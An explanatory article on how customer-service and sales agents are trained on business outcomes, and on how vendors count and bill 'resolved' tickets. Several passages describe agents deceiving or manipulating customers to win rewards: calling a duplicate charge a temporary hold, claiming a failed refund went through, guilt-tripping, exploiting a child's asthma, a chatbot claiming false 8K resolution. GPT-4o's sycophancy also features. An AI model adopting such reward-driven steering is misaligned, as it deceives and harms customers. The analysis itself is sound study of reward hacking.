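# Training customer-service and sales agents on business outcomes

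## Rewarding an answer and rewarding what the customer does next

An AI customer-service agent is a program that talks with a company's customers and acts on their requests. It is built on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Connections to the company's own systems let the agent look up an order, file a refund or hand the conversation to a human employee (called escalation). Sales agents use the same technology to recommend products and take orders. The company that sells the agent is the vendor, the shop or airline that deploys it is the business, and the person who talks to it is the customer.

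A business can judge a customer-service or sales agent by its answers or by what the customer does next, such as buying, cancelling, writing again or going quiet. Some vendors bill for these later events, and some train their agents on them. The choice matters most in training, because training changes the agent towards whatever raises its score.

Suppose a customer buys a pair of headphones from an online shop for $60, sees two $60 charges on their bank statement, and opens the chat window to ask why. The right answer depends on the shop's payment records. The second charge may be a temporary hold, which the bank will drop automatically after a few days, or the shop may have taken the money twice and need to refund one payment. In this example, the shop took the money twice.

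### How training changes an agent

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to say or do. For the message about the double charge, the policy gives each possible reply a probability. It might give a high probability to some version of "I have filed a refund", a lower one to a request for the order number, and a very low one to replies that nobody would want. The policy is encoded in the billions of numbers inside the language model, which training changes, and no engineer writes it by hand.

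Vendors usually start with a model that can already write fluently and train it further for a particular use, which is called post-training. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The rating is called the reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that imitation shows the model what good answers look like, whereas reinforcement learning gives it feedback on how useful its own answer was. That feedback often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's ratings to imitate their judgement.

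For the double charge, the procedure might sample four replies. One finds the duplicate and files the refund, and it scores 0.9. Another asks for an order number already in the chat and scores 0.4. The other two are vague apologies that score 0.2 each. The update makes the first reply more likely. Over many thousands of messages, the policy shifts towards whatever kind of reply scores well. Because the reward is a single number, it doesn't record why a reply scored well.

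The source of the reward therefore matters. Fin's *Reinforcement Learning*, a short explanation from a vendor of customer-service agents, lists whether the issue was solved, customer satisfaction, corrections and quality reviews by human staff, and efficiency measures such as handling time. A quality reviewer judges what the agent wrote, but whether the issue was solved also depends on what the customer does afterwards.

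### Two kinds of reward

An answer-based reward is a function r(x, y) that scores the agent's reply y given the conversation so far, x. A grader can compute it as soon as the reply exists, with no customer present. *RAPID* (2025), a paper on training small language models, uses this form for mathematics and coding problems, where the score may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Customer service has no such answer key, so graders score qualities of the reply instead. The reward in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) is a weighted sum of scores for dialogue quality, compliance with policy, correct use of software tools, agreement with a rubric and length, each with a weight of 1, and formatting, with a weight of 0.2.

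An outcome reward is a function r(z), where z is a later event, such as a closed ticket or a purchase. The reply reaches z only by way of the customer. The agent sends y, and the customer reacts in some way c, which depends on x and y and also on the customer's patience, knowledge and bank balance. Then z follows from all three. Averaged over the customers who might be at the other end, the reward that a reply can expect is

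R(x, y) = Σ P(c | x, y) · P(z | x, y, c) · r(z), summed over all reactions c and events z.

If seven in ten customers go quiet after a given reply, and going quiet earns 1, that reply is worth 0.7.

A learning algorithm can treat an outcome reward as a noisy score for giving reply y in conversation x. *RAPID* notes that its method works unchanged with random rewards, so the same mathematics of training applies to both kinds of reward. They differ in the term P(c | x, y), the probability that the customer reacts to the reply with c. An answer-based reward has no such term, while an outcome reward rises whenever the customer's reaction shifts in the right direction, for whatever reason, so it can teach an agent to influence the customer as well as solve the problem.

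Researchers have built or proposed rewards based on several kinds of outcome. In *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2025) proposes rewarding a sales agent for conversion, meaning that the customer takes the step the seller wants. Liu reports no experiments but notes that this signal is sparse and noisy and may not arrive until the conversation is over. Simulated customers avoid the wait. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), a simulated customer responds to each candidate reply, and the reply receives +1, 0 or −1 depending on the emotion in that response. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) combines a simulated customer's final satisfaction with a turn-by-turn score for matters such as dialogue logic, empathy and compliance.

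In research on reasoning models, "outcome reward" has a different meaning. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes it as a reward for a correct final answer, in contrast to a reward for each step of the reasoning. Such a reward is answer-based in the sense above, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the answer or acting on it.

Now score some replies to the customer with the double charge. Let the outcome reward be 1 if the customer sends nothing more for three days and 0 otherwise. (Vendors' real rules for counting a conversation as resolved differ in their details.)

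Suppose the agent confirms the duplicate charge, files the refund and explains that the money will take five working days to arrive. A grader that can see the payment record gives this answer close to full marks. But the customer is short of money and writes again the next morning to ask where the refund is, so the outcome reward is 0. If the agent instead calls the second charge a temporary hold that will disappear by itself, the grader scores the answer near zero because the payment record contradicts it. The customer is relieved and closes the window, so the outcome reward is 1.

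The outcome reward is sometimes more accurate than the grader. Suppose the agent writes "I have refunded the second charge" when its refund request has failed. A grader that sees only the conversation gives the reply a high score because it is courteous and appears complete. The customer finds no refund on the next statement and complains. The complaint comes too late to count under the three-day rule, but under a thirty-day rule the outcome reward is correctly 0.

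The timing of the event a reward is based on can matter as much as the kind of reward. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products while the simulated customer could not. They measured the customer's real benefit as −1 for a purchase that failed the customer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and otherwise the price of the cheapest adequate product divided by the price paid. When the training signal was the customer's opinion at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose but real benefit fell below zero; one trained model claimed 8K resolution for televisions that lacked it. An opinion at the end of a chat depends on what the customer expects, and the agent has just shaped those expectations. When the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving an opinion, satisfaction and benefit rose together.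 A language model played the customer in training, so the size of the effect among real shoppers is uncertain.

### Four uses of the same metric

Companies have four uses, which are easy to confuse, for a figure such as the share of conversations that end without another message.

Vendors report how many conversations an agent closes and bill by that number, but neither practice changes the agent by itself. A support manager can read on a dashboard that the agent closed 62 percent of last week's conversations, and on Monday the agent will reply exactly as it did on Friday. Charging the business, say, a dollar for each closed conversation gives the vendor a reason to want a higher figure, but the agent changes only when the vendor acts on that reason.

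Companies also use business outcomes to choose between models. A vendor with two versions of an agent sends half the customers to each (an A/B test) and keeps the version that closes more conversations. The test doesn't train either version, but if the winner is ahead because it tells the story about the temporary hold, every customer now gets the version that tells it. Companies also train agents on these outcomes. The vendor feeds the result of each conversation back as a reward, and every update changes the policy. Training can therefore build up habits that no starting version had, which choosing among a handful of existing versions cannot do.

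Only choosing between versions of the agent and training it shape how the agent behaves. Reading a figure on a dashboard does not, unless a manager keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until the figure improves, which is a way of choosing between versions.

The same signal can be used both to train a model and to test it. OpenAI has described such a case, its April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, the company ran small A/B tests, which track the same ratings among other measures, and users seemed to like the model. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together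 had weakened the main reward signal, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings. A thumbs-up is also a much milder signal than a sale. Still, a model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups will also collect them in any A/B test that counts them, which makes the test a poor check on that fault.

### Steering, by fair means and foul

An agent can raise the closure figure by fixing the customer's problem. If it files the refund and the money arrives, the customer has no reason to write again. The agent can also raise the figure by changing what the customer believes or chooses, which is steering. Steering isn't necessarily bad. For example, telling a customer that the refund takes five working days keeps them from writing on day two, and it is also good service.

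The mildest form is informing, which means giving the customer relevant facts and leaving the conclusion to them. In the support case, the agent says that the second charge is a duplicate and gives the date by which the refund should arrive. When a sales customer is hesitating between vacuum cleaners at $180 and $320, the agent says that only the $320 one has a carpet brush.

Persuasion argues for a particular choice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as open about its goals and reliant on facts and sound reasons, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. The support agent might advise the customer to wait for the refund instead of disputing the charge with the bank, because the refund is already on its way and a dispute could take longer. The sales agent might recommend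 the $320 model to someone with two dogs and carpet in every room.

Manipulation works by pressure or by exploiting a weakness, and it need not involve false statements. The support agent could make the customer feel guilty by saying that each further message takes help away from people with urgent problems. The sales agent could learn that the customer's daughter has asthma and mention her attacks in every message until the customer buys the more expensive filter. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which interpret the European Union's law on AI, give examples close to sales and customer service, such as advertising predatory financial products to people in financial distress. The Act's ban applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely, so making a customer feel guilty over a $60 ticket would probably not be banned.

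Deception steers customers by causing a false belief. The temporary hold is an example from customer support. In sales, an agent might say that two vacuum cleaners are left at this price when the warehouse holds four hundred. True statements can also mislead. Suppose a customer asks about the double charge and the agent replies, "Your order came to $60 and the payment went through." The reply is true, but a customer who knows little about bank statements may well conclude that nothing is wrong.

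It is awkward to ask whether a program meant to mislead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids the question by defining persuasion as promoting a claim while operating as though it were true, and deception as promoting a claim without doing so. By this definition, an agent that calls the second charge a hold in the chat while logging it as a duplicate in the shop's accounts is deceiving the customer. An agent that has misread the record is not, though the customer is $60 short either way. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), under the European guidelines the prohibition on manipulative techniques also requires no human intent to deceive, and lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason so long as it explains the system's objectives and functioning.

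Authors do not agree on how these categories fit together. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, as do El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses an older definition by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Anyone who inspects an agent's conversations has a practical reason to keep the categories separate, because comparing the transcript with the shop's records can expose the false claim about stock but will not reveal anything wrong with the messages about the daughter's asthma.

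Real conversations also mix the categories. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who, in one session, cites sound evidence on the health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body. Counting the manipulative phrases would not show how much harm they did. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds or behaviour.

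Much steering is legitimate. A customer who asks which vacuum cleaner to buy wants the seller to change what they believe, and helping people choose is a large part of a seller's job. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that some customers pay to be persuaded, as with coaching and weight-management services. A rise in conversions after training may therefore mean that the agent has become better at matching people with products or that it has learned which parents worry most, and the shop's order system records the same sale in both cases.

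## What vendors count as a resolved ticket

A sale is a definite event, but solving a customer's problem often produces no such event in the helpdesk, the software that a business's staff use to handle customers' messages. The helpdesk keeps a record of each request, called a ticket, which contains what the customer and the agent wrote. A refund, however, arrives or fails to arrive at the customer's bank, outside the helpdesk. A vendor that charges for each solved problem therefore needs a rule for deciding, mostly from the conversation, when to count a problem as solved. Vendors call each counted problem a resolution.

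Four large vendors have rules for what counts as a resolved ticket. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out the rules for Fin, the software company Intercom's agent, and a separate page covers businesses that run Fin inside another company's helpdesk. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains how the helpdesk company revised its rules in May. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, announced its price in April 2026. The consultancy OnTheFuze describes what that price covers, and TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game* gives HubSpot's waiting period. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports the definition given by a senior product executive at Salesforce, which sells customer-management software.

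| Vendor | What counts | What the vendor excludes | Waiting period | Who or what decides | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | The customer says the last answer helped, or leaves after it without asking for more. Intercom also bills for handoffs that the business has configured | Greetings, clarifying questions that get no reply, default escalations, failed procedures, spam | 24 hours of silence in other companies' helpdesks; Sher gives no figure for Intercom's own | The customer's words or silence | $0.99 |
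| Zendesk | The agent handles the request alone, and a language model finds that it solved the problem | Small talk, escalations, conversations that fail the check | 72 hours by default for messaging and email; voice differs | Fixed rules, then Zendesk's language model | No published rate |
| HubSpot | The agent shares a source, such as a help article, or completes a configured action | Handoffs to a human | 72 hours | A fixed rule | $0.50 |
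| Salesforce (Help Agent) | At least two turns of messages, no explicitly negative final feedback, and either no escalation or explicitly positive feedback | Conversations of fewer than two turns, negative feedback, escalations without positive feedback | 2 hours for messaging, 10 minutes for voice | A fixed rule, applied to the customer's feedback | $2 |

### Fin's confirmed and assumed resolutions

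Intercom counts a confirmed resolution when the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped". It counts an assumed resolution when the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help. If the customer asks a follow-up question or asks for a person, the issue is still open. Intercom charges the business $0.99 for either kind of resolution, at most once per conversation.

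Intercom can count a conversation as resolved only if Fin has given a substantive answer. If Fin asks the customer with the double charge for an order number and the customer leaves, Intercom records an abandoned conversation and charges nothing. If Fin replies that duplicate charges usually disappear after a few days and the customer leaves, Intercom charges $0.99. Fin may send a follow-up message after four minutes of silence, but this doesn't affect the count.

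According to Sher, when a customer finds Fin's answer frustrating and simply leaves, Intercom counts an assumed resolution and bills for it. If Fin detects the frustration and escalates, the business pays nothing, and Sher advises businesses to set up escalation rules so that this happens more often. Such rules help when customers type something angry, but Fin can't detect frustration if the customer's only sign of it is closing the window.

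Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. Sher mentions no deadline for returning. The charge stands if the customer instead starts a new chat or phones the shop.

Handoffs are more complicated, because Intercom bills for some and not for others. A business can write a procedure for Fin, which is a sequence of steps for one kind of request. Suppose the shop's procedure for damaged goods tells Fin to collect the order number and photographs and then pass the customer to the claims team. When Fin completes it, Intercom charges $0.99. If another customer with damaged goods asks for a person straight away, Fin passes them to the same team and the business pays nothing. It also pays nothing when Fin escalates under a rule that the business has set for its whole workspace. So the price of a handoff depends on where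 the business wrote the instruction. Charging for the first case is defensible, since Fin has done the paperwork that an employee would otherwise do. But nobody has solved the customer's problem yet, and Intercom keeps these handoffs out of Fin's resolution rate while putting them on the bill. (It also charges for sorting sales leads, at up to $9.99 each.)

Sher writes that Intercom never bills for a conversation in which the customer explicitly asks for a human. But the same page describes an exception. With the "collect information" setting, Fin asks for details before it hands the customer over. If the customer asks for a person and then stops replying when Fin asks for these details, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Fin's page for other helpdesks lists a request for a person as unresolved, with no such exception.

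Intercom still charges for a resolution when an employee joins the conversation or closes it by hand, as long as Fin has answered and the customer has not asked for more help. Under this rule, a wrong answer would count as a resolution even if an employee noticed and corrected it before the customer complained.

### Zendesk's waiting period, channel by channel

Zendesk's waiting period appears in different places as 2 hours and as 72 hours, and both figures have been correct because the period varies by version and channel. According to Zendesk's help pages in March 2026, its standard messaging agents waited for 72 hours of inactivity. With the paid advanced add-on, messaging agents waited 2 hours after the customer's first message by default, which businesses could extend to 72, and email agents waited 72 hours after the first message.

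Zendesk has since abolished the add-on and, according to *Zendesk AI Review 2026* (Díaz, 2026), moved the advanced features into all its plans between 11 May and 12 June. Díaz writes for Aissist, which discloses on the page that it competes with Zendesk, but the review quotes Zendesk's own documents. In August, those documents set the default end of a conversation at 72 hours after the first message.

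For messaging, the best-supported current rule is 72 hours by default, which the business can change. Email also has 72 hours. Voice has its own timing. Putri (2026) reports in *Zendesk AI agent resolution rate*, an article from another competitor, that Zendesk ends email, messaging and voice conversations at different points, but does not give the times. The March rules also used 72 hours for automatic replies that suggest help articles. In May, Zendesk stopped charging for a separate kind of automatic reply, which it sends after sorting tickets by topic, language or mood.

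Zendesk's pages are less consistent about when the 72 hours begin. As Díaz points out, some count from the first message and others from the last activity. Robylon (2026), a third competitor, describes the email rule as 72 hours of inactivity. If a customer writes at nine on Monday morning and again at nine on Wednesday, the conversation ends on Thursday morning when counted from the first message and on Saturday morning when counted from the last. A complaint on Friday would fall within the 72 hours only under the second rule. A refund that takes five working days would arrive too late under either.

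Zendesk says that at the end of the window, fixed rules first check whether the request was genuine and whether the agent handled it from beginning to end. A language model then reads the whole conversation and assesses whether the agent solved the problem. Zendesk bills only for conversations that pass both checks, which it calls verified resolutions. A conversation that the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up, but that lacks the additional signs of success, is called a contained resolution and is free.

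This is a stricter test than Intercom's, since a customer's silence alone no longer produces a charge. The model still works from the text, so it can fail to detect that the agent announced a refund but never made it. Díaz found no published accuracy rate for the check and no outside audit.

The market-research firm IDC, in *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents*, gave a starting price of $1.50 per automated resolution in 2025, but Díaz found no current published rate in August 2026. Zendesk's plans include a monthly allowance of $2 to $10 for each employee who uses the helpdesk, and automated resolutions draw on it.

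### Silence at HubSpot and Salesforce

HubSpot used to charge $1.00 per conversation. It now charges $0.50 per resolved conversation, according to CMSWire. OnTheFuze reports that a conversation counts as resolved only if the agent shares a content source or completes an action the business has configured, and that HubSpot charges nothing when the agent hands the customer to a human. TechTarget adds that the charge applies if the customer does not escalate within 72 hours.

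This condition concerns what the agent did. If the agent sends the double-charged customer a link to an article about temporary holds, it has shared a source. The article may be accurate, but it doesn't apply here because the shop really did charge the customer twice.

Salesforce's rule relies more on what the customer says. A Help Agent conversation counts as resolved only if it has at least two turns of messages, which excludes people who open the chat and leave immediately. The customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative, and either the conversation must end without an escalation or the final feedback must be explicitly positive. Salesforce could therefore still charge when a customer asks for a person and then praises the agent, although Mansfield, who advises businesses on negotiating with Salesforce, understands that it does not charge after an escalation.

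Martin asked whether a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor counts as a success. Prasad Raje, the Salesforce executive, replied that the company cannot know why a customer closes a tab or what they do next, and that only events within the conversation matter. If the customer has exchanged enough messages and gives no feedback, the conversation counts as a resolution when the session times out, after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a call.

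In its announcement, Salesforce promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under Raje's definition, that promise covers customers who say they are unhappy or ask for a human, but not those who leave without saying anything. Presumably many of the customers the phrase brings to mind are in that second group.

A business that disputes a charge can get a report from Salesforce with counts, resolution figures and transcripts. Raje said the report is meant to verify that Salesforce applied its rules correctly, so it would confirm the charge even if the customer got a wrong answer and left without replying.

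### Deflection, containment and resolution

Support managers have long used two other measures that are easy to mistake for resolution. Deflection counts requests that never reach human staff, whether the customer found the answer in a help article or gave up because they couldn't find the contact button. Containment is narrower and counts only conversations that an agent handles from beginning to end with no human staff involved. Neither measure requires that the customer's problem be solved, which is what resolution is supposed to mean.

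Some vendors use "resolution" to mean containment alone. The helpdesk company Re:amaze, in *How AI Agent Resolutions Are Counted and Billed*, defines a resolution as a conversation that its agent handles entirely and does not escalate, and charges up to $0.85 for each one beyond the business's plan. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* is stricter, requiring a complete answer, no handoff and a language model's judgement that the agent resolved the conversation. Fin's assumed resolutions and Salesforce's silent ones are closer to Re:amaze's definition, because they are containment with a few added conditions, such as a real answer or a second turn of messages.

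Zendesk insists that resolution is different from deflection, and its bill reflects the difference. Its headline rate since May does so much less. Until 18 May 2026 the company calculated the automated resolution rate as

verified / (unassisted + assisted escalations + contained + verified) × 100.

Unassisted conversations contain only small talk or system replies, and assisted escalations are those in which the agent helped before a human finished the job. The new formula adds contained resolutions to the top line:

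(contained + verified) / (unassisted + assisted escalations + contained + verified) × 100.

Putri gives an invented example of 1,000 conversations, of which 300 are contained, 200 verified, 400 assisted escalations and 100 unassisted. The old formula gives 20 percent and the new one 50 percent, though neither the agent nor the number of billed resolutions has changed. Zendesk also applied the new categories to up to two years of past conversations, so its dashboard may now show higher figures for last year too.

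HubSpot and Salesforce both report their own resolution rates. HubSpot's is 65 percent, according to CMSWire, and Salesforce claims 70 percent for 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. Without a common definition of a resolved ticket, these rates don't show which company's agent solves more problems.

### Six hard cases

In every row of the next table, the customer's problem is unsolved. "Success" means that the vendor's rule, as written, would count the conversation as a billable resolution. In the first five rows the agent has given an answer, and the Salesforce conversations have at least two turns.

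| What the customer does | Fin | Zendesk | HubSpot | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up without a word | Success | Success if the model passes the transcript | Success if the agent shared a source | Success |
| Gives up and phones instead | Success | Success if the model passes the transcript | Probably a success | Success |
| Opens a new conversation | Success, and the new one can count too | Success if the model passes the transcript; a second charge depends on the channel and timing | Probably a success | Success, and a new session can count too |
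| Believes a false answer | Success | Success if the model passes the transcript | Success if the agent shared a source | Success |
| Says "thanks" to a wrong answer | Success (confirmed) | Success if the model passes the transcript | Success if the agent shared a source | Success |
| Asks for a person, then goes silent | Not a success, unless "collect information" is on | Not a success once the agent escalates | Not a success once the agent hands over | Not a success |

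Most of these rules don't account for a customer who phones, because the call happens outside the conversation. Zendesk's March help page treats one person's visits over several channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. Raje's answer about the closed tab also applies to phone calls. HubSpot's treatment of calls is less certain because TechTarget does not say whether a phone call counts as escalating the case.

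New conversations cause the same problem. Zendesk says its 72-hour window prevents it from charging twice when a customer comes back with the same issue. But it counts each device separately, so the window may not protect against a second charge when a customer starts on a laptop and returns on a phone. Salesforce's session lasts two hours, so a customer who tries the advice overnight and writes again the next morning starts a new one. If the customer goes quiet again, the business can pay $4 for one unsolved problem.

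False answers matter most for steering. If the customer believes the story about the temporary hold and writes "thanks, that helped", Intercom records a confirmed resolution, which sounds like the safest kind, and Salesforce receives explicit positive feedback. A model that checks only the transcript can't compare the answer with the payment record.

Only the last row goes mostly the other way, and in that case the customer has explicitly asked for something. The rules detect dissatisfaction fairly well when customers express it. They do much worse when customers say nothing, and worst when customers are content because they believed something false.

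### A bill for 1,000 conversations

Suppose a shop uses Intercom's Fin and receives 1,000 conversations in a month. Customers confirm that Fin resolved 250 of them, and Intercom assumes it resolved another 420 because those customers left without asking for more help. The other 330 are escalated, abandoned or spam, and the shop pays nothing for them. It pays $0.99 for each of the 670 resolutions, or $663.30, and its dashboard shows a resolution rate of 67 percent.

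Suppose that 15 percent of the assumed resolutions, or 63 conversations, were failures. The shop pays $62.37 for them. If every confirmed resolution was genuine, the agent helped 607 customers, so the real resolution rate is 60.7 percent and the shop has paid about $1.09 for each customer helped. If 20 of the 63 customers later return to the same conversation, Intercom deducts $19.80, and the shop still pays $42.57 for the other 43 failures.

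Handoffs configured in the shop's own procedures would add to the bill without changing the resolution rate. If 80 of the 330 other conversations ended in such handoffs, the bill would rise by $79.20 to $742.50, and the dashboard would still show 67 percent.

Most shops can tolerate an error of $62.37 a month. The labels matter more if the vendor trains on the same records. With a reward of 1 for every resolution, the 63 failures would get the same reward as the 607 successes, and about one reward in eleven would go to a conversation that left the customer without help.

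The 15 percent is invented, and published evidence on the real share is thin. The most specific figure comes from a feedback thread that James (2024) opened on Zendesk's forum, titled *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* One business tested the feature that replies to new tickets with suggested help articles and found that about 30 percent of the roughly 100 tickets involved had not in fact been solved automatically.

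According to the business, Zendesk counted a resolution if the customer opened a suggested article and neither the customer nor the staff replied publicly within 72 hours. In the business's example, a customer wrote early on a Thursday, looked at the articles and found no help. The staff were busy and answered on Monday morning, more than 72 hours later, so Zendesk counted an automated resolution while the customer was still waiting for a human. Under such a rule, an AI agent appears to resolve more tickets when the support team falls behind.

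Zendesk's staff replied that more than 90 percent of tickets reach a solution within 72 hours, and that they had expected the click and the waiting period together to prevent false counts. They later said they were studying whether to add a language-model check to these replies. The March 2026 help page still describes the rule for article replies without such a check.

Other businesses in the Zendesk thread reported trouble with explicit confirmations. Tickets closed as if the customer had clicked "Yes, close my request", but customers insisted they had not. One business suspected that security software was automatically opening the links in emails. Another had ruled that out in its own case after checking with a customer's IT staff. In May 2024, another user in the thread described chats that counted as resolutions although the customer had left with the problem plainly unsolved.

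These are complaints from people who had a reason to post, and the 30 percent comes from one small, informal test of an older feature. It can't be used as the error rate for Fin's assumed resolutions or Zendesk's current check. Estimating those rates would require following up with a random sample of silent customers and asking whether their problem had gone away.

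## Sales, retention and workflow outcomes

A support agent can solve a problem without changing the customer's mind. If a shop charged a customer $60 twice, refunding one payment fixes the problem whatever the customer believes. A sale is easier to count, but it consists of the customer's decision to buy, just as a saved cancellation consists of a decision to stay by a customer who came to cancel. A support agent that closes tickets by steering customers is avoiding its job, but a sales agent's job is largely to influence these decisions.

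Sellers usually measure their success by a conversion rate. *SmartSalesBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents sell to simulated customers, defines it as

CR = (sessions that end in a purchase / all sessions) × 100.

The formula has no term for whether the product suits the buyer or whether the agent described it truthfully. *Business Arena* (2026) tests agents in a simulated marketplace and also measures conversion. It separately scores how often the agent's replies avoid materially false claims, so an agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

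Even together, the two scores don't account for customers who should buy nothing. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) distinguishes an adviser, who helps buyers compare options and leaves them free not to buy, from a seller, who also guides suitable buyers towards the next step. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a company that tracks how AI models answer shoppers' questions, but the distinction doesn't depend on the company's data. By this standard, a good sales reply recommends no purchase if nothing fits. A reward for conversion, however, gives 0 both to "None of our vacuum cleaners is light enough for your stairs" and to a reply so rude that the customer leaves.

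### What vendors charge for

Sierra, a vendor founded by the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, charges for many of these decisions. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists saved cancellations, upsells and cross-sells alongside resolved support conversations. An upsell moves the customer to a more expensive version, such as the $320 vacuum cleaner instead of the $180 one, and a cross-sell adds another product, such as a box of filters. Sierra also mentions online purchases and saved memberships, and compares this pricing to online marketing, where advertisers pay for each conversion.

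Sierra and the business agree in a private offer on what counts and how to count it, according to Sierra's entry in the software marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. An outsider can't tell, for instance, whether Sierra charges for an upsell that the customer reverses the next morning. The best-known general rule comes from Taylor, whom Morgan quotes in *Is Bret Taylor's Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?* as saying that the business pays nothing if the agent transfers the case to a person.

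Sierra argues that this pricing aligns its incentives with those of the business, since it earns money only when the business gains. For upsells, this argument holds for Sierra and the business but leaves out the customer. A business generally wants what the customer wants when resolving a complaint, but if it sells the $320 model, it takes in another $140 whether or not the customer owns a carpet. Businesses do care about returns, bad reviews and lost repeat custom, but those costs arrive later, and a contract that charges at the moment of sale doesn't pass them on to the vendor.

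Other vendors differ in how closely they tie their prices to sales. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Salesforce negotiates some contracts priced on how much its agents increase revenue by helping salespeople close deals. Intercom doesn't price Fin on purchases. If a shopper asks for running shoes under $100 and Fin suggests some, Intercom bills its ordinary $0.99 for a resolution and charges nothing extra for filling a cart or checking out. Intercom earns the same whether or not the shopper buys, so its pricing gives it no direct reason to make Fin pushier. However, a business comparing two versions of an agent may still prefer the one that sells more.

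### Why a qualified lead costs ten times as much

A lead is a possible customer a salesperson might pursue. Fin can question leads on a website and decide which ones are worth a salesperson's time. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a lead meets the business's criteria and routes it accordingly, and $0.99 when Fin finds that it doesn't.

The business writes the criteria. Intercom suggests company size, industry, budget and region, among others. According to Fin's training material, a business can make some conditions compulsory and require at least one match from a second group. For example, a lead might have to give a work email address, come from a company with at least 1,000 employees, and either belong to a target industry or have a particular use in mind.

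Suppose 100 leads write in and 30 meet the criteria. The bill is 30 × $9.99 + 70 × $0.99, or $369. If Fin also qualifies ten leads that narrowly miss the criteria, the bill rises by $90. The business sets the criteria, but Fin applies them, and the vendor earns more for each lead Fin qualifies.

Some criteria for qualifying a lead, such as company size, are hard to manipulate because a salesperson can look them up. Budget and intent depend on what the lead says, which the agent can influence. Instead of asking, "What have you set aside for this?", the agent might say, "Most companies your size find $20,000 manageable. Would that be realistic for you?" A lead who answers "probably" now meets the budget condition, so the agent has steered the lead into producing a billed outcome before anything has been sold.

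Salespeople limit this problem because they talk to the leads that Fin passes on and will complain after a week of pointless calls. Nobody talks to the leads that Fin wrongly turns away, so the price at least pushes towards passing on bad leads, a mistake that the business can notice.

Refunding the fee for bad leads would only partly correct the vendor's incentive to pass them on. Suppose the vendor cancelled the $9.99 charge whenever a salesperson rejected a lead. If the salesperson accepts a lead with probability q, the vendor earns 9.99q dollars on average by passing it on and 0.99 dollars by turning it away. Passing it on earns more whenever q is above 0.99/9.99, or about one in ten. That threshold would suit some businesses. Intercom's *Building outcome-based pricing for Fin for Sales* notes that a company with large contracts may set a low bar to avoid missing anyone, while a company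 with few salespeople may want to filter aggressively. The tenfold price difference is the same for both companies, so the vendor's threshold would be too.

Intercom has already corrected one such price. In August, according to Sher, it charged the full $9.99 for sending a lead to sign up without a salesperson. By late November it had a separate $0.99 rate, but only for routes that the business marks as self-serve. Existing routes stay at $9.99 until someone changes the setting.

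Intercom considered charging a percentage of closed revenue instead, and gives two reasons for rejecting it. The first is that sales are hard to attribute to Fin. Before a contract is signed, a salesperson may give a poor demonstration, the product may break down or the buyer may lose the budget, and Fin controls none of these. Stripe, the payments company, similarly warns in guidance quoted by PYMNTS that a sale could result from a marketing campaign or the time of year. The second is that measuring revenue would require Intercom to connect to every business's sales records and follow each deal to its end.

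Both reasons are good, and the choice also benefits the buyer because a human salesperson stands between Fin and the contract. The drawback is that Fin itself decides which leads are qualified, whereas anyone can verify the payment from a signed contract. When the paid event is closer to the conversation, it is clearer that the agent caused it, but it is also easier for the agent to bring it about with words alone.

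### Saved cancellations

Sierra doesn't publish its rule for counting a cancellation as saved, but Stripe publishes one for the offers that businesses show to subscribers who try to cancel online. According to Stripe's *Retention performance*, Stripe counts a save only if the customer accepts an offer and is still subscribed seven days later. If the customer cancels within that time, Stripe reverses the save.

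Suppose 100 subscribers start to cancel and see an offer. Thirty accept it and stay, 30 cancel, and 40 leave the page without doing either. Stripe excludes the 40 and reports a save rate of 30/60, or 50 percent. This is sensible because, although some of the 40 will have changed their minds, others may have been unable to find the last button, and a business shouldn't get credit for that. But all 40 keep paying, so under a contract that counted everyone who came to cancel and was still a member a week later, the same page would have 70 saves.

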